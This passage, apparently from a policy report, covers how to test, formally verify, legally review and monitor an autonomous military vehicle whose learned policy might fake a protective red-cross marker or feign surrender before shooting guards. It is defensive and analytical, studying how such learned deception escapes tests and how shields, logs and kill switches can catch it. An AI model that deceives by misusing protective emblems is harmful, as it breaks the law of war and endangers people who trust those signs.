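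An overall bound on the violation rate can be correct for the test conditions but useless once conditions change. Suppose the agent misuses the marker in 1% of night crossings near a headquarters and never otherwise. If such crossings make up 0.1% of the test, 30,000 runs include about 30 of them, and there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 involves a violation. If the army then uses the vehicle mainly against headquarters, and 20% of its 10,000 daily engagements are such crossings, it can expect 20 violations a day.

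Correlation between runs causes a different error. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 100 on each of 300 maps, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given map. Testers then have only 300 independent results and a bound of 1 in 100. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures cluster in real software. The surroundings may keep a system in a situation it handles badly, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely. They also found cases in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with some. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a long series of successes may mean only that testing hasn't yet reached a cluster.

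An agent's memory can also link test runs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains information between sessions is not the same test subject from one week to the next. Testers can avoid this by resetting the memory before each run, provided the army will also reset it before each mission.

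### Searching for failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find a problem confined to one situation in a thousand. In the example of the night crossings, 10,000 runs of only crossings near a headquarters would produce about 100 violations, but testers would have to know to look there.

One method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles, and earns a reward when the system under test fails. It earns more for failures that arise in likely ways, which discourages absurd scenarios. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an early use was to find the most likely ways that aircraft with a prototype avoidance system could collide in mid-air. At the checkpoint, the second agent could choose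 the guards' positions, the weather and the prize, and earn its reward whenever the vehicle misuses a cue. The second agent needs no access to the vehicle's neural network.

Directed search seems to help find failures. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) compares it with random testing in three environments, with a budget of 150,000 cases. The directed search used a model trained on earlier results to predict which cases would fail, and the cases it selected failed more often than the random ones.

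But a search that finds nothing doesn't justify the 3/n bound, because its runs are not a random sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet. Testers can partly correct for this by weighting the violations they find. If the search picks night crossings 50 times as often as they will occur in the field, each violation found there counts as one fiftieth. The weighting requires a decent estimate of how often night crossings will occur, so testers should also report results from a random sample.

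### Checking every case

Some limits are simple enough for a computer to check in every possible case. One example is the attack rule, which forbids the vehicle to attack while it shows a false marker and for 30 minutes afterwards. The shield enforces this rule with a clock, and a program checks the shield by keeping its own count of the minutes left on the ban.

Each clock has 31 values, from 0 to 30, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 possible states. Every minute the vehicle can show or hide the marker and try to fire or not, which makes four choices per state and 3,844 cases in total. The program starts with both clocks at zero and follows every choice until it finds no new states. If the shield is correct, the clocks always agree, so the program reaches only 31 states, and the shield blocks every forbidden shot.

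Now suppose a programmer made the clock start when the marker goes up instead of restarting every minute that it stays up. The program would find sequences like this:

1. The vehicle shows the marker from minute 0 to minute 30.
2. At minute 31 it takes the marker down. The shield's clock has already run out.
3. The vehicle fires, although the ban should last until minute 60.

Tests in which the marker showed for only a minute would never reveal this error. This procedure is a simple form of model checking, which searches all the states of a model for a violation of a rule. The result holds for any neural network, because the program tried every choice a network could make, but it requires that the shield has correct information about when the marker is visible. For example, the proof no longer applies if the motor that lowers the sign jams and the sensor still reports "hidden".

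The number of states grows quickly with the number of vehicles. If ten vehicles each have their own 31-state clock, there are about 800 trillion combinations. Model checkers can avoid checking many of these individually, but large teams are still difficult to verify.

Chance events can be part of the model as well. *RECREG* (2026) describes two ways to calculate the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. The exact way multiplies matrices of transition probabilities, and the statistical way samples m paths, where

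m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

This gives an estimate within ε/2 of the model's true value with at least 1 − δ confidence. Getting within 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 184 million paths. The 3/n rule needs far fewer because it applies only when no violation has occurred, whereas this formula has to work for any violation rate.

Researchers have also applied model checking to trained policies, such as one for managing blood platelet stocks (*COOL-MC*, 2026). But the result is only as reliable as the formal model being checked. Nallur describes a check on an autonomous aircraft's ethical planning that assumed a single context, which its designers had foreseen.

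### Proofs about a neural network

Reviewers can examine the network directly if there is no shield or if they want to know how much depends on it. They specify a range of sensor readings and use a verification tool to check whether any reading in that range makes the network prefer the marker. The tool may prove that none does, find one that does, or run out of time.

A small example shows why this is hard. Suppose a reading x lies between 0 and 1, and the network gives the marker a score of x and the unmarked approach a score of x + 0.4. The marker always scores lower. But a tool that bounds each score separately finds 0 to 1 for the marker and 0.4 to 1.4 for the unmarked approach. These ranges overlap, so the tool can't prove that the marker always scores lower. If it splits the range of x into three equal parts, the scores no longer overlap within any part, and the proof succeeds. With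 20 readings that each needed three parts, there would be about 3.5 billion pieces to check. Better tools track how the two scores move together, which greatly reduces the splitting, but the worst case is still exponential.

The annual competition for these tools roughly shows what they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,618 problems with networks ranging from about 100 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to 138 million. The upper figure is misleading because it comes from an image classifier that accounted for only 18 of the problems. The same classifier was the largest network in 2025, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of its problems allow only one pixel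 to change. The collision-avoidance networks, which are closer to a combat agent, have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The vision transformers, a more modern design, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their creators shrank them for the competition.

Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem, but verification tools have become easier to build. The tool that came second in 2026 took two months to create with an AI coding assistant, so a defence ministry could reasonably ask for the same proof from two independent tools. Agents built on large language models are still too large to verify. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), existing verifiers all work at scales far below that of any modern foundation model, a class that includes large language models.

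Most of these proofs also cover only a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still cause harm over time. A proof about a whole encounter needs a model of how the world, including the guards, responds. The bounds get looser with every step, and the work grows with the number of quantities in the model. *VESPA* (2026) reports proofs that covered the full length of one task but had to stop before step 200 on another.

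Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory and teams of agents among the main open problems. Both matter here. An agent that faces hidden information usually benefits from remembering what it has seen, but to check a policy with memory, a tool must consider every history that could have led to the present decision. If the tool errs on the side of including impossible histories, it may report violations that could never happen.

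Some tools map where a network goes wrong instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network in the survey, computing an exact map of the unsafe readings took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Such a map could show reviewers which sensor readings lead to the marker, and so where to test, but it can't certify that the remaining readings are safe.

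### Proofs about a shield

A shield is usually much simpler than the policy it constrains, and a proof about the shield remains valid when developers retrain the policy. However, *VESPA* notes that the shield itself must be provably safe and must stay in place after deployment.

When nobody knows the exact model of the world, developers can estimate one from recorded runs and allow for the uncertainty. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tries this on a grid of 49 squares with a forbidden block in the middle. Without a shield, the worst possible controller almost always enters the block. With a shield, the guaranteed upper limit on that risk was 18.9% with 3,000 recorded episodes and 2.3% with 120,000. The true risk was lower, but even the better guarantee would be far too weak for a ban on misusing a protective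 emblem, and a battlefield has far more possible states than this grid.

The emblem rule doesn't need such estimates. If a transmitter can send 65,536 codes, and every message has to pass through a filter that blocks the codes reserved for medical units, testers can try every code. A robot's possible movements can't all be listed this way. Developers could prove that the robot never meets their written definition of a surrender cue, but it could still feign surrender by moving in ways that fall just outside that definition.

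| Claim | What the proof must assume | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The transmitter never sends a listed code | Every message passes through the filter | Provable |
| The team never attacks within 30 minutes of a false listed cue | Each vehicle knows at once what the others have shown | Provable for small teams |
| The network never prefers the marker within a stated range of readings | The sensors stay within that range | Often provable for small networks without memory |
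| The agent never creates and exploits a false impression over a whole encounter | An accurate model of the enemy's behaviour and beliefs | At best in toy models |
| The agent never feigns surrender by its movements | A complete definition of what looks like surrender | Not provable; tests and substitute rules only |

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in military command after reviewing 240 documented testing practices. The record doesn't support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but if the methods mature, it can support narrower claims, such as those about limits that software enforces while the system runs.

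### From the simulator to the field

In a simulator, testers know the true state of everything. The rule monitors in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) read only the simulation's model of the world, which includes casualty records and clearances. In the field, a monitor must rely on sensors and reports, which may contain the same errors as the agent's.

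The simulated enemy may be wrong too. If real guards trust the marker more than the simulated ones did, the agent will have a stronger incentive to exploit that trust in the field than it had in testing. Other problems hardly appear in a simulator. Diller and colleagues mention the reliability of a hardware kill switch and resistance to physical tampering.

Physical trials can check the assumptions that matter most. The testers could raise and lower the vehicle's sign in rain, mud and darkness and compare its real position with the sensor's reading. After 300 trials without an error, they could put the error rate below about 1%, but that limit is still 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000. On a training range, they could replace the red cross with an invented sign that the guards have orders to respect.

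Physical trials are slow, so the simulator should help choose which ones to run. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses results from an easier-to-test substitute to predict where the real target will fail, and corrects the predictions as results from the target come in. In tasks that included driving and a four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods did.

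Evidence also expires when the system changes, though not all of it at once:

| Change | Clean test runs | Proof about the network | Proof about the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | Void | Void | Stands |
| Compressing the network to fit a smaller chip | Void | Void | Stands |
| A new transmitter or display | Void | Stands if the inputs and outputs keep their meaning | Void |
| A new cue on the list | Testers can rescore the logs if these recorded the cue | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |
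| A new enemy or region | Void | Stands within the same range of readings | Stands |
| New teammates | Void | Stands within the same range of readings | Void for the attack rule |

Compression alters the numbers in the network, which may reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. This is easy to overlook because the agent seems to behave as before. The same network can also give slightly different results on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and set a tolerance of 0.0001 to judge borderline cases in the competition.

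A system's behavior can change without anyone modifying it. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of activity at sea and passes it, along with inferences from earlier observations, from one watch officer to the next. These inferences affect what the system does, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing its memory would preserve the tested system but defeat its purpose. A checkpoint vehicle has less need to remember previous missions. Its developers can prevent this kind of drift by fixing the policy and clearing the memory before every crossing, though the vehicle then also loses what it learned about the guards.

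## Reviewing, fielding and monitoring the agent

Once the checkpoint vehicle has a test report, someone has to decide whether an army may use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing or buying a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

### The legal review

The Protocol lets each state choose its own reviewers. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons since 1974, using military lawyers in each service. Britain also uses service lawyers, while Sweden has a standing delegation that includes medical and technical experts. Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland have review procedures too. More than 170 states belong to the Protocol, so only a small minority are known to carry out the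 reviews it requires. States rarely publish the results, and outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer has had to judge a deceptive tactic that an agent learned by itself.

*Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) describes disagreements about whether a review must cover only the prototype or later versions as well, and only the hardware or also the software and even the training data. A review limited to the prototype or the hardware would be nearly useless here, because two vehicles can differ only in their networks, and one may show a false medical marker in 96% of crossings while the other never does.

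If the vehicle selects the marker in most simulated crossings, that deception is part of its normal use. A manufacturer might object that reviews concern only normal use, and that rifles are legal even though a soldier could fire one from a fake ambulance. But the soldier decides to use the ambulance, while the vehicle selects the marker without being told to. A tactic that appears once in 10,000 runs is harder to classify, and a reviewer could reasonably approve the vehicle on condition that it carries no changeable sign.

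A reviewer also has to consider whether an enemy could deceive the agent. White, Kwik and Velenczei ask in their Lieber Institute article how reviews should deal with an enemy who manipulates a system's recognition of protected signs, but leave the answer to later work. Reviewers need to test for this separately, because a vehicle that never displays a false red cross may still be deceived by one.

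For an agent's own deceptive tactics, a reviewer could work through this checklist:

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What can the agent display, transmit or imitate? | The full action list, an inspection of the hardware, and a list of the codes and keys it can reach |
| Could it have learned to exploit legal protection? | The training scenarios, and the rules that the simulated enemy followed |
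| Did anyone reward or demonstrate deception? | Every version of the reward code, and any human games used in training |
| Which deceptive tactics does it use? | Grouped recordings, observer-model results and officers' labels |
| Does any tactic need a law-abiding enemy? | Paired runs with the enemy's legal restraint on and off |
| Do the limits hold? | Counts of violations and of blocked proposals, and the assumptions behind each proof |
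| What can change after delivery? | The update plan, the rules for clearing memory, and the names of those who can stop the agent |

Much of this evidence belongs to the supplier, so the army should secure access to it in the purchase contract. International rules are unlikely to help. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey said that nothing in the talks' report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

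### American, British and NATO rules

National policies add further requirements. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Britain's is JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence. NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Governments can change such policies without passing a law, so a reviewer should check for amendments since those dates.

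| | United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons with autonomous functions, but not cyber tools | AI throughout defence | AI that the alliance and its members use |
| Approval | Senior officials, before development and again before fielding, with exceptions | Depends on an assessment of ethical risk | Each member state decides |
| Unintended behaviour | People must be able to detect it and switch the system off | Developers must assess and reduce the risk of harm | People must be able to detect it and switch the system off |
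| Learning after delivery | New tests if learning changes how the system operates | Continued testing, especially as a system learns or moves to a new setting | Testing throughout the system's life |

The American rule on learning is the most concrete. Read strictly, it practically rules out letting the agent learn freely in the field, because the agent would need new tests after every update. These tests check whether the system still operates safely and as intended, but they can miss a deceptive tactic. A vehicle that has learned to fake a medical marker gets through more checkpoints than before, so the update will look like an improvement unless the testers count false markers.

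The same problem affects any rule about "unintended behaviour". An operator notices when a vehicle drives into a ditch, but may not question a tactic that works. The army therefore has to state in advance that any use of a protected cue without entitlement counts as unintended behaviour, however good the results. The American directive also does not cover cyber defence agents like those Kwik and Wiese worry about, although the law of war and the Pentagon's general policies still apply to them.

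### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

An army can freeze the policy before use or let the agent keep learning from real encounters. Freezing ensures that the army uses the policy it tested. Learning in the field is especially risky with deception, because the agent can earn reward by exploiting real guards who obey the law.

Suppose the vehicle shows the false marker in only one crossing in 1,000 at delivery, which a test could easily miss. Under the earlier update rule, with the marker's advantage of 0.65 and a step size of 1, the rate rises to 2.5% after five updates and 56% after eleven. If the vehicle updates itself once a day, then in less than two weeks an agent that passed its tests is breaking the law on most crossings.

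The best argument for letting an agent keep learning in the field is that the enemy also adapts. Once opponents have seen a feint several times, they may stop reacting to it or set a trap for it. The evidence from Stratego is mixed. DeepNash's fixed policy lost to many top players, but Ataraxos's fixed policy beat the best of them. A frozen agent may also face radar or jamming that its simulator did not include.

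The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General use this term for weapons whose operator can't predict the outcome of using force, whether because of their design or what happens during use. An agent free to invent new ways of approaching an enemy would seem to fall under this ban, but one that only learns to correct for worn steering probably would not.

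Predictability doesn't prevent perfidy, though. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links predictability to the ban on indiscriminate attacks and calls for users to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. A frozen vehicle that always fakes the marker and then shoots one guard has entirely predictable effects. The same paper's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people would rule out this vehicle. The ICRC proposes this partly because it doubts that such weapons could reliably spare the wounded and those who surrender.

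For most uses, it is better to freeze the policy in the field and retrain it at home. The vehicles send back their recordings, developers train a new version against the enemy's current methods, and testers check it before release. But if the enemy changes its methods every two weeks and a release takes three months, the agent will always be out of date. An army could shorten the delay by delivering several approved policies and letting the vehicle switch between them. Testers would also have to test the switching, since one policy might show a cue that another then exploits.

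### When a new version needs a new review

Every retrained version should be tested again, but sending each one back for legal review would take too long. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva expert group (GGE on LAWS), would have states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. That threshold could miss a new deception, because a vehicle that learns to fake a medical marker may select the same targets and engage them in the same way as before, and change only how it approaches them.

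A better threshold would also cover what the agent shows to the enemy. A new legal review makes sense when:

- the agent gains an action, a display, a transmitter or a new kind of decoy;
- developers change the reward, or train against an enemy with different rules about whom to spare;
- testers find a deceptive tactic that the last review did not consider, or a familiar one becomes much more common;
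- the army wants to use the agent in a new kind of conflict or alongside allies who read the law differently.

Testers should compare each version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, not with the last one released. Suppose lawyers review any version that feigns damage at least five percentage points more often than the version it is compared with, and each monthly release adds one point. If testers compare each release only with the previous one, the lawyers will never review the change, but after a year the vehicle will feign damage 12 points more often than they were told.

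### What to record

After an incident, investigators will want to know whether anyone designed the deception. They will need the agent's development history to find out, because a false marker looks the same in a recording whether someone designed it or the agent learned to use it on its own. Developers should therefore keep every version of the reward, the action list and the simulator, copies of the policy saved throughout training, and the reports that people received about the agent's behaviour.

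| What the records show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The marker first appears by chance and spreads as it wins, with no change to the reward | Undirected |
| The marker spreads just after developers add a bonus for fooling the enemy's classifier | Designed |
| The agent uses the marker from the start, after copying recorded human play | Learned from people; investigators must ask who chose the recordings |
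| Several versions exist, and managers picked the one that used the marker most | Undirected at first, then adopted by people |

The last row is the hardest case. No one rewarded the marker, but if managers knew about it and chose that version for its high success rate, that was much the same as asking for it. If they didn't know about the marker, the records should show that too, which is one reason for an honest developer to keep them.

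In the field, the vehicle should record what its sensors detected, which policy version was running, what orders it had, which actions the shield blocked, and what it displayed and transmitted. A separate sensor should confirm what the sign showed, in case it jams. The log should also hold the probability of each available action and the random number that decided between them. Investigators can then tell whether displaying the marker was a 1-in-1,000 accident or the agent's usual choice, and rerun the decision with one input changed.

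These records could incriminate the people who keep them, so a copy should go to an inspector outside both the developer and the unit. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before, which makes later deletions easy to detect but doesn't prevent false entries. It also does little to help the injured side, because the investigations that the GGE on LAWS text would require are internal.

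### Who may suspend the agent

The agent should be easier to stop than to restart. Any operator or commander who sees it use a protected cue it is not entitled to use should be able to stop that vehicle immediately. The officer responsible for the whole fleet should then disable the agent on every vehicle, because they all run the same network and have probably learned the same trick. The vehicles may still be usable under remote control. Only the reviewing authority, with a lawyer's agreement, should approve restarting the agent.

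*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that if an agent may act in unforeseeable ways, a responsible official could not authorise it without some means to limit and revoke its authority. The argument comes from negligence law, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. An off switch is a modest burden compared with the harm that a fleet of vehicles posing as ambulances could cause.

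But an operator may be too slow. If the vehicle reaches the guards four minutes after the marker appears, and a warning takes three minutes to reach a busy operator, the operator has one minute to act. The vehicle should hold fire automatically as soon as its own monitor detects a false cue. It still needs enough power to take down the red cross and report where it is. If all its systems were switched off, it might stop in front of the guards with the cross still showing.

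### When the tactic appears only in simulation

Suppose the vehicle has never misused a marker in the field, but a later simulation shows it shooting a guard after pretending to be an ambulance. Its developers might blame the simulator, and they could be right, since agents often exploit loopholes that don't exist outside. The army should still treat the result as a warning until somebody has checked:

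1. Save the run, the policy and the random numbers before anyone retrains the agent.
2. Pause new deliveries, and disable the relevant sign or signal on vehicles already in use.
3. Find out whether the real vehicle could do the same thing, and whether real guards would react like the simulated ones.
4. If it could, remove the means and retrain. If it couldn't, look for substitutes it does have, such as following a genuine ambulance.
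5. Test the new version in scenarios that the developers have not seen, and send the result to the reviewer and the commanders who use the vehicle.

The third step may need a physical trial. The fifth step matters because an agent retrained on the scenario that exposed it may learn to behave well only in that scenario.

### The Geneva negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to work on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week. The report left open whether the agreement should be a treaty.

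Austria told that meeting that the result was well below its expectations and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found the text weaker than the progress that led to it, but thought it was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

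The parties decided in Geneva on 21 November to keep talking until 2028, but Russia blocked a mandate for formal negotiations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American opposition. States have therefore still not agreed that any new rules will be binding. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in its 2026 yearbook that states also still disagreed about which weapons to ban and which only to restrict.

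The December 2025 draft does not mention perfidy or protective emblems. It covers them only indirectly, by requiring states to use autonomous weapons in accordance with the law of war. None of the main late changes that the expert group's chair described on 3 September concerned deception, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). One of those changes removed a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, buying or stockpiling weapons that they can't use lawfully. That paragraph could have covered a vehicle that depends on false markers even before it was deployed.

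The December draft says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", but it does not define these parameters. If they mean the target types, the area and the duration, a vehicle could learn to fake a red cross without changing any of them. Turkey told the United Nations meeting on 4 September that the clause in the later text still allows autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised. That reading would leave even more room for deception, because an agent might well learn to use a false medical marker to protect itself.

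The draft also applies only to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It would cover the checkpoint vehicle if the agent could choose to shoot a guard, but not if a person always fired the gun and the agent chose only the route and the marker, even though the guards would be deceived in the same way. A future draft could cover more of these cases by also requiring a review when the signs, signals or conduct that a system presents to the enemy change.
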